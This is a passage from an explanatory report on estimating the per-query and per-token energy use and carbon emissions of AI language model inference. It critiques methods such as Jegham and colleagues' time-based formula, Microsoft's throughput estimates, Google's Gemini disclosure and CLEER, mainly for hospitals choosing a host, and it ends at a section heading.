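Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters. Jegham and colleagues also give them the same host, server type and PUE, so the sixfold gap in estimated energy for the medium request must come from response times. Their formula implies about 40 seconds for the older model and about 7 for the newer one. The faster service may have used smaller batches, more chips per request or better software. The first two would usually raise the energy per token and better software would lower it, but any reduction in time lowers the formula's estimate.

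The estimates for some small models are also odd. A short request is estimated to use 0.11 Wh on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, twice as much as on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI sold as a smaller and cheaper model, has a higher energy estimate than GPT-4o because Jegham and colleagues concluded that it ran on older A100 chips. They based this on speed: OpenAI's version produced tokens 60% more slowly than GPT-4o, while Microsoft's version was faster. To check their conclusion, they compared energy estimates for Microsoft's version, assumed to run on H100s, with estimates for OpenAI's version on either chip. For longer answers, the difference was statistically significant whichever chip they assumed for OpenAI. The test confirms that the two services ran at different speeds, but it can't identify the chip. OpenAI's version could also have been slower because it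 ran larger batches, in which case GPT-4o mini might have used much less energy than estimated.

The DeepSeek rows have the same problem, and it matters more there for a hospital choosing a host. Jegham and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 70% between DeepSeek's and Microsoft's servers on long requests to Microsoft's better hardware and data centres. But the PUE values they use for the two hosts differ by only 13%, and they assign both servers the same maximum power, so the rest of the gap comes from response time. If DeepSeek's answers were slow because each server handled hundreds of requests, its servers may have used less energy per answer than Microsoft's. A hospital that chose the faster host to save energy could then use more.

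### Starting from the whole server's throughput

Researchers at Microsoft led by Felipe Oviedo avoid guessing a batch size. Their study in the journal *Joule* starts from the number of tokens a full server produces:

energy = server power × output tokens ÷ server throughput × PUE

Throughput already reflects the number of requests in progress. The researchers took it from published tests, mostly by NVIDIA, of open-weight models on H100 servers. They set the typical power of an eight-GPU server at about 7.1 kW, 70% of its 10.2 kW maximum, and let PUE vary mostly between 1.05 and 1.40.

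For Llama 3.1 405B, two of the researchers' sources give 2,050 and 3,662 tokens a second with the same number of chips, precision and request lengths. At 7.1 kW and a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token answer would use 0.35 Wh at the lower speed and 0.20 Wh at the higher one. Even a measured throughput can therefore be uncertain by nearly a factor of two. The researchers simulated 10,000 queries of varying length and got a median of 0.39 Wh for this model.

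Their headline figure is a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of the simulated queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. It combines Llama 3.1 405B with two other models of more than 200 billion parameters, a size they consider reasonable for closed models such as GPT-4o. An earlier version, in *Energy Use of AI Inference* by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, gave a median of 0.34 Wh. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, cautions that the standard query has a median of only 300 output tokens. With 5,000 output tokens, typical of a reasoning model, the median rises to 3.91 Wh.

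The range of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh mostly reflects differences in answer length, model and server power. It doesn't account for the fact that a provider's servers might be running at half capacity, because every throughput figure comes from a server at full capacity.

#### Do public estimates run too high?

Microsoft's researchers base the factor of 4 to 20 mentioned earlier on public figures that assume a server handles one request at a time. For Llama 3.1 70B, AI Energy Score's result is 1.01 Wh after conversion to 8-bit weights, compared with the researchers' median of 0.09 Wh. For Mixtral 8x22B, the International Energy Agency estimates about 1.25 Wh, compared with the researchers' 0.06 Wh. Measurements on busy servers are much closer to the researchers' figures. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ML.ENERGY leaderboard lists 0.04 Wh, and Caravaca and colleagues report 0.05 Wh after the same conversion.

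That conversion assumes that 8-bit weights raise throughput 1.7 times, which is generous given that Chung and colleagues measured a median energy saving of 11% in large batches. The argument doesn't depend on the conversion, because without it Caravaca and colleagues' figure would be 0.08 Wh, still within the expected range, and AI Energy Score's would be even further outside that range.

The same method also shows how much a wrong batch size can distort a time-based estimate. NVIDIA's throughput figure for Llama 3.1 70B, with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, is 11,082 tokens a second. At 7.1 kW and a PUE of 1.2, the request uses about 0.21 Wh, whereas Jegham and colleagues estimate 4.5 Wh.

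All the study's authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI services and benefits from low energy estimates. They declare this, and the inputs are public, so others can repeat the calculation. Some of their inputs even make energy use look too high. They use 1,300 tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1 on ten H100s, but LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per eight H100s, with separate servers processing the input. The higher throughput would cut their estimate for that model almost twentyfold.

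The median of 0.31 Wh per query is still too low for estimating a hospital's total use, because a median doesn't reflect how much energy long answers use. In the study's projection, a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 GWh, a mean of 0.73 Wh each. Part of the difference is a factor of 1.31 for networking, spare servers and quiet hours, but the mean is still about 0.56 Wh without it. A hospital that multiplied its number of queries by the median would get less than half the total that the study's method implies.

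#### Long inputs on a full server

The estimates have a larger gap for long inputs such as clinical records. The main analysis fixes the input at 500 tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that they model long inputs only to a limited extent. In their throughput table, a server running Llama 3.1 70B produced 14,686 output tokens a second when each request had 128 input tokens and 128 output tokens, but only 1,840 when the input increased to 2,048 tokens and the output length stayed the same.

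By these figures, an extra input token took about 32 microseconds of the whole server's time, which leaves about 36 microseconds for each output token. If the server draws about the same power throughout, an output token used about 1.1 times as much energy as an input token. The ratio was 150 or more for a single user, about 35 in a small batch and 8.4 in Caravaca and colleagues' larger batches, so it keeps falling as the server handles more requests at once.

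For the 20,000-token patient record and 200-token summary from earlier, those times give about 1.5 Wh with a PUE of 1.2, nearly all of it for reading the record. This estimate extrapolates well beyond 2,048 input tokens and assumes that none of the record is cached. The study's main formula, which uses throughput for short inputs, would give about 0.03 Wh. On a busy server, removing irrelevant documents from the input may therefore save far more energy than shortening the summary.

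### Timing a model that can also be metered

Mistral offers some of its models both as downloads and through an API. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, used this to test whether response time can serve as a proxy for energy consumption. They ran Mistral-7B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo on six types of NVIDIA GPU, sending 100 prompts in batches of eight and repeating the set ten times. They then sent the same prompts to Mistral's free and paid APIs.

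Krupp and colleagues compared time per token because Mistral's paid API produced shorter answers than the models running on a local H100 PCIe, a lower-power version of the H100. Their totals work out to about 6.6 milliseconds per token for Mistral-7B through the API and 5.6 on the local GPU. For Mistral NeMo, the times were 6.6 and 7.1. They conclude that time per token is a reasonable proxy for energy, and they use the H100 PCIe to represent Mistral's servers.

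That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The local figure divides the time by all the tokens from eight simultaneous requests, so each request received only about 22 tokens a second. The paper doesn't specify how many API requests ran at once. If the researchers sent them one at a time, 6.6 milliseconds is the time per token for a single request, or about 150 tokens a second, on a server that may have been answering many other users. The two figures would then be similar by coincidence. Krupp and colleagues do warn that a provider can use several GPUs to answer faster while drawing more power.

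#### Rated power and measured power

The study also compared two estimates of the energy used to run models locally. The first multiplied running time by 90% of the chip's rated power (TDP), and the second came from CarbonTracker, a program that reads power while the model runs. The TDP-based estimate was 16 to 43% lower than CarbonTracker's, with the largest gaps for PCIe cards.

Dividing CarbonTracker's energy by the running time gives a surprising result for Mistral-7B.

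| GPU | Rated power (TDP) | Average power implied by CarbonTracker | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 PCIe | 250 W | 388 W | 0.95 mWh |
| A100 40 GB | 400 W | 446 W | 1.06 mWh |
| H100 PCIe | 400 W | 585 W | 0.90 mWh |
| H100 | 700 W | 758 W | 1.07 mWh |
| H200 | 700 W | 785 W | 1.04 mWh |

Every chip appears to run above its rated power for the whole test. Krupp and colleagues attribute the excess to power conversion, cooling and other parts of the card. That seems unlikely to explain a 55% excess on an A100 PCIe, since a card normally slows down to stay within its power limit. CarbonTracker may also have counted the computer's processor and memory, or multiplied the total by a PUE. If so, the 16 to 43% gap comes partly from a difference in system boundary and isn't a general correction for TDP-based estimates.

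#### Why 0.9 mWh per token is so high

The H100 PCIe's 0.90 mWh per token equals about 3.3 J. Comparing this figure with other results requires knowing which tokens the study counted. A footnote mentions output tokens, while the discussion refers to "processed tokens". The H100 runs totaled 327,674 tokens, or about 3,300 per prompt. The one prompt shown is a single sentence, so almost all of the counted tokens must be output under either definition.

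On that basis, Mistral-7B used about 36 times the roughly 0.09 J per output token that Caravaca and colleagues' figures imply for Llama 3.1 8B in a full batch, and about as much as Llama 3.1 8B used when handling a single request. A batch of eight should have used less energy per token than a single request. The wider system boundary may explain some of the excess, and so may the software, because the researchers appear to have used general PyTorch code instead of a production serving program. In a fixed batch, the GPU may also have to finish the longest of the eight answers before starting the next group.

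The 0.9 mWh figure may be reasonable for a hospital that runs a small model with similar code, but it is probably far too high for Mistral's own API.

#### Matching the API to a local set-up

A follow-up covers much longer inputs. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, tested Mistral-Small-2603, a mixture-of-experts model with 119 billion parameters, of which it uses 6 billion per token. They varied the input from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and the output from 500 to 2,000, and made each prompt start differently so that the server couldn't reuse stored results. They measured 15 local set-ups, combining three groups of GPUs with batch sizes from 1 to 16, and fitted the same type of equation to time and energy:

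time or energy = c₀ + c₁ × I + c₂ × I² + c₃ × O + c₄ × I × O

Here I is the number of input tokens and O the number of output tokens. The squared term accounts for attention, and the last term accounts for the extra cache read for each output token. The researchers also fitted the time equation to Mistral's API, found the local set-up whose times were closest to the API's, and used its energy equation to estimate the API's energy use.

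The equation for the best match, two H200s handling one request at a time, gives 0.56 Wh of GPU energy for a 20,000-token record and a 500-token summary. The terms involving input contribute 0.20 Wh of this, about a third. For a 200,000-token record and a summary of the same length, the estimate is 5.9 Wh, and the input accounts for 94% of it. This is good evidence that an energy formula for long records needs an input term, and that a linear formula underestimates the energy for very long ones.

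The match to a batch of one is weaker evidence about Mistral's servers. It was the smallest batch tested, and the fit was loose. For the shorter example, the API would take about 4.0 seconds and the matched set-up 2.9. Krupp and colleagues acknowledge that similar times can come from different hardware, power draw or serving arrangements. A provider is unlikely to run a busy service one request at a time, because that would waste most of its hardware's capacity. It could reach the same speed with larger batches spread over more GPUs, using much less energy per request. The paper's absolute figures for the API are therefore likely to be too high, even though they leave out the energy used by the rest of the server and by idle machines.

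### Which speed does Token Arena divide by?

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, compare 78 endpoints, meaning particular versions of a model as particular providers offer them. Their ranking includes joules per correct answer, which they calculate from this formula:

energy per output token = TDP × utilisation × PUE × (1 − sparsity saving) ÷ tokens per second

Utilisation is set at 70% unless the provider discloses a figure, and the saving from sparsity (computation the chip can skip) is zero by default. The result depends on the definition of "tokens per second". Gao and colleagues define their standard output speed as that of a single stream with 10,000 input tokens, which is the speed one user sees.

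Their worked example uses this single-user speed. It concerns GPT-OSS 120B on a chip from Cerebras, a company that makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer:

23,000 W × 0.70 × 1.20 ÷ 2,988 tokens per second = 6.5 J per output token

This would be correct only if one user had the entire wafer. Gao and colleagues recognise the problem and divide the figure by 36, to 0.18 J, because several requests share the chip. They give no measurement or source for that divisor.

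The discrepancy is larger in the next step. At 0.18 J per token, about 2,900 tokens per problem and 78% accuracy, the example gives about 670 J per correct answer, but the published ranking lists 6.2 J. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to a further "batch-size adjustment", which divides the result by 108 and is also unexplained. Together, the two adjustments reduce the original estimate almost 4,000-fold.

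They argue that the precise numbers matter less than the differences between endpoints, since the highest figure for GPT-OSS 120B is 6.2 times the lowest. But their adjustments are far larger than that difference, and applying them unevenly could reverse the ranking. They also state that an H100 uses roughly 0.1 to 1 Wh (360 to 3,600 J) per output token. That entire range is above the 260 J that even Llama 3.1 405B used when running alone on sixteen GPUs.

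A hospital can use speed measured through an API to compare how long clinicians will wait. To convert that speed into energy with this formula, the hospital would need the provider's whole-server throughput, which it can't measure from outside.

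## Estimates tied to similar open models and to company figures

Providers can measure their servers' power and throughput directly, so they could publish the figures that outsiders have to guess. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a single number for ChatGPT, and in August Google published some of these figures for its Gemini app. Both companies' figures are per query, not per token. In September 2026, a research and advisory company combined such disclosures with tests of open-weight models to estimate energy per token for many closed models, a method it called CLEER.

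### Google's figure for a Gemini prompt

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They all work for Google and could read the power supplies of its servers. They identified every model the app uses, including small ones that classify and route prompts, and the machines that run those models. Then they calculated:

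energy per prompt = machine power × time assigned to the model × PUE ÷ number of prompts

The time covers a day or more, including periods when machines are idle. The total already reflects how many requests shared each machine, so there is no need to guess the batch size. Such guesses caused the largest errors in the time-based estimates described earlier.

The paper breaks the figure down for Google's whole fleet and for the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt.

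| Part of the energy | Whole fleet | Most efficient data centres |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 Wh | 0.01 Wh |
| Sum | 0.24 Wh | 0.17 Wh |

Google also gives a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which imitates a typical benchmark by counting only busy chips in the most efficient data centres. Restricting the estimate to those data centres lowers it from 0.24 to 0.17 Wh, and counting only the chips lowers it further to 0.10 Wh.

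The overhead multiplier of about 1.7 mentioned earlier (0.24 divided by 0.14) converts a fleet's average chip energy into a total. It is too low for benchmarks that keep their chips fully loaded, which are closer to the 0.10 Wh case. By Google's numbers, a chip-only figure from such a benchmark would have to be multiplied by 2.4 to represent a prompt on the whole fleet. The multiplier may be higher for other companies, because Google's data centres have an average PUE of only 1.09. It could be much higher for a hospital's own server that is idle most of the night.

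The figure excludes training, data storage, outside networks and the user's device. It also covers only text prompts, so it can't be used for a question about an X-ray image.

### What the median hides

The 0.24 Wh that Elsworth and colleagues report is one model's average energy per prompt, not the energy of the middle prompt itself. They calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

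Suppose an app sends 60% of its prompts to a small model that uses 0.2 Wh on average, 30% to a larger one that uses 0.5 Wh, and 10% to a reasoning model that uses 10 Wh. The median by Google's method is 0.2 Wh, but the mean is 1.27 Wh. If the reasoning model's average doubled to 20 Wh, the mean would rise to 2.27 Wh and the median would stay at 0.2 Wh.

Google chose the median because a small share of prompts use disproportionate energy and pull up the mean. These prompts have many tokens or run on lightly used models. A clinician who pastes in a patient record sends a prompt with many tokens. To estimate total energy use, a hospital would need the mean, which Google hasn't published. In the Microsoft simulation described earlier, the mean was nearly twice the median even for ordinary queries.

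The method also makes changes over time hard to interpret. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines. But the median can also drop suddenly when the middle prompt moves from a large model to a small one. In the invented app, the median would have been 0.5 Wh if the small model had served only 40% of prompts. Replacing a large model with a small one saves energy without making either model more efficient, and Google doesn't separate these savings from gains in efficiency.

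### Why the figure gives no energy per token

Google gives no token counts for the median prompt. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google doesn't precisely define a prompt either.

Because the token counts are missing, estimates of energy per output token vary widely. If the input used no energy, 0.24 Wh (864 J) would equal 4.3 J per output token for an average answer of 200 tokens, or 0.86 J for an average of 1,000. At these rates, a reasoning answer of 3,000 tokens would use 3.6 Wh or 0.72 Wh, respectively.

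Publishing the token counts would narrow this range but wouldn't be enough for clinical work, because input and output tokens need separate factors and a single total can't determine both. Google would have to report figures for at least two kinds of prompt with different mixes of input and output, such as short questions and document summaries.

In a footnote to *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Google's Vahdat and Dean (2025) caution that their result is a snapshot that doesn't represent all Gemini text prompts or predict future performance. They add that no independent party has verified the data. The figure is still useful as a rough check on estimates for short text questions. If a formula gives 10 Wh for such a question on a busy service, the formula is probably wrong.

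### Altman's 0.34 Wh

In a June 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, which he described as "about what an oven would use in a little over one second" (quoted in Adolf, 2026, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*). Elsworth and colleagues object that he did not explain the measurement boundary or the method, so it is unclear whether the figure includes idle machines or cooling. Altman also did not give a token count or list the models involved.

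If "average" means the mean, ChatGPT's figure would be better for estimating total energy use than Google's median. A thousand queries would then use 340 Wh. A hospital could use the figure to estimate its own total only if its staff asked the same mix of questions as ChatGPT's users did in mid-2025.

Adolf compares Altman's figure with Google's 0.24 Wh and Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, and concludes that an ordinary chatbot answer uses about a third of a watt-hour. That is reasonable for a short text exchange in 2025, but the three figures are less consistent than they look. Google's is a median with a known boundary, Altman's is an average with an unknown boundary, and Epoch AI's is calculated from a guessed model size and a 500-token answer.

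### Have companies published anything newer?

AI companies have published few figures on their models' energy use or emissions. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in late September that no AI company, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies were becoming less open about environmental impact as their models grew. Mistral has published emissions for a 400-token answer, which the next section covers.

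The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) include no new figure per prompt. According to *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, the report gives the same 33-fold reduction as the 2025 paper. Google also found that, as of January 2026, its newer Ironwood chip was 3.7 times as carbon-efficient as the TPU v5p. That comparison doesn't give the energy of a prompt, which also depends on the model and the length of the answer.

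OpenAI's more recent figure is for water use. In September 2026, CEO Sam Altman said that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond, but warned that he was giving the number from memory and it might be wrong (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*).

Company totals include electricity use that a median per prompt leaves out. Joshi (2026), in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, reports that Google's electricity use rose from 31 TWh in 2024 to 43 TWh in 2025, the largest increase in its history, and attributes most of the rise to generative AI. At the median of 0.24 Wh per text prompt, a 12 TWh increase would require about 137 billion extra prompts a day, so median text prompts are unlikely to explain much of it. Longer prompts, video, training, search and cloud customers could all have contributed,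 but the company total doesn't show how much each one added.

### How CLEER estimates a closed model

The Sustainable AI Group developed CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range) and released it on 29 September 2026. The company's founders are Sasha Luccioni, who led the AI Energy Score project, and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly of Salesforce.

The researchers first metered the energy use of more than 20 open-weight models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 tests that processed more than 425 million tokens. They varied the hardware, the batch size, the serving software's settings and the way they split each model across chips. This corrects the main weakness of AI Energy Score, which handles one request at a time.

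Next, they match each closed model to the open-weight models that perform most like it. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* says the match is based on "observed performance", and Saporiti's (2026) *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* specifies speed. They then project the closed model's energy use onto power curves measured in the tests. This gives a distribution of possible values, which is why the name includes "range".

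This kind of matching gives a range of estimates. Suppose, for example, a closed model sends each user 80 tokens a second, and three metered set-ups of open-weight models reach the same speed.

| Set-up | Requests at once | Server power | Server throughput | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, older chips | 16 | 5.0 kW | 1,280 tokens/s | 3.9 J |
| Large model, newer chips | 48 | 6.0 kW | 3,840 tokens/s | 1.6 J |
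| Medium model, newer chips | 100 | 6.5 kW | 8,000 tokens/s | 0.8 J |

The closed model could resemble any of them, so a fair estimate would run from 0.8 to 3.9 J per output token.

The per-token values cover only the chips' energy use. The dashboard's published results also include the host server, idle capacity, cooling and power distribution, with a default PUE of 1.45, a US average. If Google's PUE were 1.45 instead of 1.09, the median Gemini prompt would use 0.32 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh.

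#### Gemini and the problem of other chips

Gemini runs on Google's own chips, called TPUs. The Sustainable AI Group says no accessible tool can directly measure how much energy TPUs use, so it can't measure open-weight models on them and use the results as stand-ins for Gemini. Instead, it starts from the chip energy in Google's disclosure and adjusts it using Gemini's observed performance, the published power characteristics of TPUs and assumptions about how Google deploys them. It repeats the calculation many times with varied inputs to see how far the result could be off.

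Google's figure for the median prompt doesn't specify how many tokens the prompt had or which model served it, so the Gemini estimates depend on assumptions about both. Comparing Gemini with a GPT model also mixes two methods, so part of any difference may come from the methods.

The same objection applies to Claude, which runs only partly on GPUs, so an estimate based on open-weight models running on GPUs may apply to only some of its requests. Saporiti reports that Anthropic's models have the highest energy estimates in the data, but those estimates alone are not enough reason for a hospital to choose Gemini over Claude.

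### Does similar speed mean similar energy?

Similar speed is weak evidence of similar energy use. In the SemiAnalysis tests described earlier, two chips gave users the same speed, but one used 13 times as much energy per token as the other.

Matching models by speed can underestimate or overestimate energy use. A provider can spread a very large model over many chips to make it fast, and matching would then pair it with a smaller model that uses less energy. Another provider might run a small model in very large batches, which saves energy but slows each user's answer, so matching would pair it with a larger model that uses more.

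CLEER handles this better than a formula with a fixed batch size, because its tests include many combinations of model, chip and load. Its range can include the true value if one of those combinations resembles the provider's servers, but may miss it if the provider uses other chips or much better private software. Calculations based on CLEER should therefore use the whole range instead of just the middle value.

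#### What the calibration proves

The Sustainable AI Group calibrates its estimates against the few figures that providers have published. This keeps the estimates from being very inaccurate overall, but it can't confirm them, because a method adjusted to fit Google's figure will come close to that figure. The estimator by Vartziotis and colleagues likewise came close to the measurements they had fitted it to.

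One or two company disclosures can at most set the approximate level of the estimates. They aren't enough to check whether CLEER ranks dozens of models correctly, and they don't cover long inputs or agents. Comparing a per-token estimate with a per-query disclosure also requires assuming how many tokens a query has.

A better test would use data not used in the calibration, such as DeepSeek's published server throughput, which showed the error in a time-based estimate. The best test would be a provider's own measurement for a named model and a stated number of tokens. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News that providers who think the estimates are wrong should "prove it with some actual data". The Sustainable AI Group says it would replace its estimate with any trustworthy figure of that kind.

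The company also has a commercial interest in the method. It helps businesses measure their AI emissions, supplies per-token factors for carbon inventories on request, and plans a data feed for carbon-accounting software.

The dashboard lists no price for the feed, and the data already on GitHub are licensed for non-commercial use. The company benefits if customers treat its factors as precise enough for their accounts, though this interest doesn't obviously favour high or low estimates. Publishing the code and data helps because others can check the calculations.

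### Differences between models

CLEER's estimates for the same task differ more than 30-fold between models. Companies' more capable models, such as Claude Opus or OpenAI's Sol, used nearly four times as much energy on average as their lighter models, such as Claude Haiku or OpenAI's Terra.

A 30-fold gap is probably too large to come from matching errors alone, and the difference between tiers agrees with the benchmarks of open-weight models. A hospital that uses a top-tier model to sort referral letters could probably save energy by switching to a lighter one that does the job well enough. If two models from different companies differ by only a factor of two, the estimate can't reliably show which one uses less energy.

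The comparison also uses the same token count for every model, but a light model that uses a quarter of the energy per token saves nothing if it generates four times as many tokens. Tokenisers also differ, so the same text can produce different token counts. The hospital's own token counts would correct for both.

Saporiti notes that GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon were missing from the data in October 2026. Estimating a new model's figures from its predecessor's is risky, because even Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 differ markedly in the data.

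#### Are newer models more efficient?

The Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its estimated energy use, and concluded that leading models "aren't necessarily getting more efficient". This result is not directly comparable with Google's 33-fold reduction. Google followed one app over a year, during which it could change both the models and the software. CLEER compares models of different ages, and an old model that is still on sale can run on new chips with new software. Newer models may also be larger, which would offset improvements in efficiency.

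Matching by speed could also hide some progress. If a provider improved its software and used the gain to serve twice as many people at the same speed, energy per token would fall by nearly half, but a method that relies on speed would not detect the change. The finding is a good reason not to assume that a new model uses less energy, but it is weaker evidence that efficiency has stopped improving.

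### Agent sessions

CLEER estimates that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy agent session more than 100 times as much. These ratios are more reliable than the absolute values because if the estimate for a model is three times too high for every kind of token, the error cancels out in the ratio.

The choice of sessions does not cancel out. The Sustainable AI Group took its workloads from public collections of chatbot conversations, server records from Alibaba's Qwen models and sessions with coding agents. A coding agent may read files and run tests for an hour, whereas the diagnostic agent described earlier finished within ten turns. Multiplying the figure for a clinical chat by 27 would therefore be little better than a guess.

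Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* reports a separate estimate by climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, based on personal logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Hausfather multiplied recorded token counts by published energy factors and got about 0.6 kWh for the median session, with a range of 0.25 to 1.2 kWh. Estimated use averaged 3.0 kWh a day, which would total 150 kWh over ten five-day weeks. That is between the 10 and 248 kWh that two methods gave for the engineer studied by Vartziotis and colleagues.

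Hausfather's sessions are hard to reconcile with CLEER's ratio. If 0.6 kWh were 27 times the energy of a chat session, the chat would use about 22 Wh, roughly the same as 90 of Google's median prompts. Hausfather's sessions may have been much longer than CLEER's typical one, or the energy factors may have been higher. Sessions have no standard length, so a count of them is a poor basis for an estimate.

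Hausfather's range is wide because of one assumption, the energy needed to reuse a cached token. The low estimate uses 1% and the high estimate 25%, presumably of the energy for a new input token. For the medical agent in the earlier example, with 7,500 new tokens and 45,000 cached ones, the total is equivalent to 7,950 new input tokens at 1% and 18,750 at 25%. The uncertainty is smaller than in Hausfather's logs because a short session rereads less text. A hospital that records new and cached tokens separately can at least calculate both ends of the range.

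### Price as a proxy

Prices are public, and a model that needs more computing seems likely to cost more. CLEER's results partly support this. In about four out of five comparisons between two models, the more expensive one also had the higher estimated energy use. Guessing at random would be right only half the time, so price is some guide to which model uses more.

This result compares price with estimated rather than measured energy. CLEER relies on speed, and large models tend to be both slow and expensive, so some of the agreement may only show that slow models cost more. The result also doesn't show that a model that costs five times as much uses five times as much energy.

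A rough calculation shows how loosely price is connected to energy use. Suppose a provider charges $10 for a million output tokens, each token uses 1 J at the chip, overheads multiply that by 1.7, and electricity costs 10 cents per kWh. The million tokens use 0.47 kWh, which costs about 5 cents, or 0.5% of the price. If the energy per token tripled, the provider's electricity bill would rise by about 10 cents. Hardware, research, staff and profit account for nearly all the rest of the price, so a provider can halve or double its price without any change in energy use.

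The price ratio between output and input tokens can also differ from the energy ratio. If a provider charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token, that ratio is fixed, whereas the measured energy ratios described earlier ranged from about 1 to 150 or more. A department that mostly summarises long records could therefore misjudge where its energy goes if it relies on spending.

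Spending can still track one department's use of one model, as long as the price and the type of work stay the same. Even then, the usage records behind the bill contain the token counts, which remain comparable when the provider changes its prices.

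## From electricity to carbon emissions

To turn a request's electricity into emissions, multiply it by a carbon intensity and add a share of the emissions from making the hardware:

emissions = electricity × carbon intensity + share of hardware manufacturing

The electricity is everything the data centre uses for the request, including cooling.

The choice of carbon intensity can change the emissions estimate severalfold. The table below holds electricity use at 0.3 Wh, Epoch AI's estimate for a GPT-4o query, and varies only the carbon intensity. The world average intensity is from Llopis-Garcia (2026), *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*.

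| Carbon intensity | What it describes | Emissions from 0.3 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| 94 g/kWh | Google's electricity in 2024, after clean-energy purchases | 0.028 g |
| 125 g/kWh | Google's 0.03 g per prompt divided by 0.24 Wh | 0.038 g |
| 287 g/kWh | Grids around Amazon's data centres (Jegham and colleagues) | 0.086 g |
| 345 g/kWh | Grids around Google's data centres in 2024 | 0.104 g |
| 350 g/kWh | Microsoft's data centres (Jegham and colleagues) | 0.105 g |
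| 483 g/kWh | World average, including fuel supply (Llopis-Garcia) | 0.145 g |
| 640 g/kWh | A gas plant at the data centre (CLEER's default) | 0.192 g |

Between 125 and 640 g/kWh, emissions rise fivefold although the request uses the same electricity.

### What each intensity includes

The figure of 125 g/kWh is Google's 0.03 g per median prompt divided by 0.24 Wh. It includes hardware manufacturing and direct emissions, so it is not the carbon intensity of a grid or power contract. Elsworth and colleagues split the 0.03 g into 0.023 g from electricity and 0.010 g from those other sources. These add up to 0.033 g, so the ratio before rounding is nearer 138 g/kWh. The electricity alone works out at 96 g/kWh, close to the 94 g/kWh that Google reports for 2024. Adding manufacturing emissions to an estimate based on 125 g/kWh counts them twice.

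Jegham and colleagues use emission factors that cover electricity only. They took Microsoft's factor of 350 g/kWh from a company data sheet and calculated Amazon's factor of 287 g/kWh from the grids where its data centres are located.

The Sustainable AI Group's dashboard uses a default of 640 g/kWh, which assumes that a data centre burns gas on site instead of drawing on the grid. Users can change this figure. On-site gas plants are a real prospect in the United States, where grid connections can take years, and Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026) reports that they could raise the power sector's emissions by a fifth. But for a data centre in Quebec, where Llopis-Garcia puts the grid at about 27 g/kWh, the default would be 24 times too high. The dashboard's carbon results already include emissions from hardware and construction, so adding them separately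 would count them twice.

### Region, and average or marginal intensity

National averages can also hide regional differences, as Canada's average of 174 g/kWh does for Quebec. Across the 17 regions Llopis-Garcia compares, electricity emissions for the same work differ 13-fold, with Sweden lowest and Singapore highest.

A hospital may know more than most customers about where a model runs, because data-protection terms often restrict where a vendor can process patient data. Llopis-Garcia recommends using the EU average carbon intensity if a contract limits processing to the EU, and the world average if the region is unknown. A promise about where the vendor stores data isn't enough, because the model may run elsewhere.

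The estimate also depends, to a lesser extent, on which emissions the factor includes and what year it is from. The US average is about 350 g/kWh counting only emissions from power stations, and 393 including those from producing and transporting fuel. Old factors can give misleading estimates because carbon intensity changes, in some places quickly. France's fell by 24% between 2023 and 2024, while the world average fell by only 2%.

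All these grid figures are averages, meaning a grid's total emissions divided by the electricity it generated. A marginal intensity counts only emissions from the power stations that increase their output to meet extra demand. Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from hydropower, which emits almost nothing, and half from gas at 500 g/kWh. The average is about 250 g/kWh, but if gas supplies every extra kilowatt-hour, the marginal intensity is 500 g/kWh.

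Average carbon intensity suits a hospital's annual accounts, which give each user a share of the grid's emissions. Marginal intensity is better for estimating how emissions would change if the hospital introduced a new AI tool. Llopis-Garcia leaves it out because it requires matching the provider's servers to hourly grid conditions, which a customer can't do.

The GHG Protocol, which writes widely used rules for emissions accounting, is examining such effects separately. Its *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) discusses how to weight existing plants that run harder against new plants built to meet demand. CLEER's on-site gas scenario resembles the second case.

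### The local grid or the electricity a company buys

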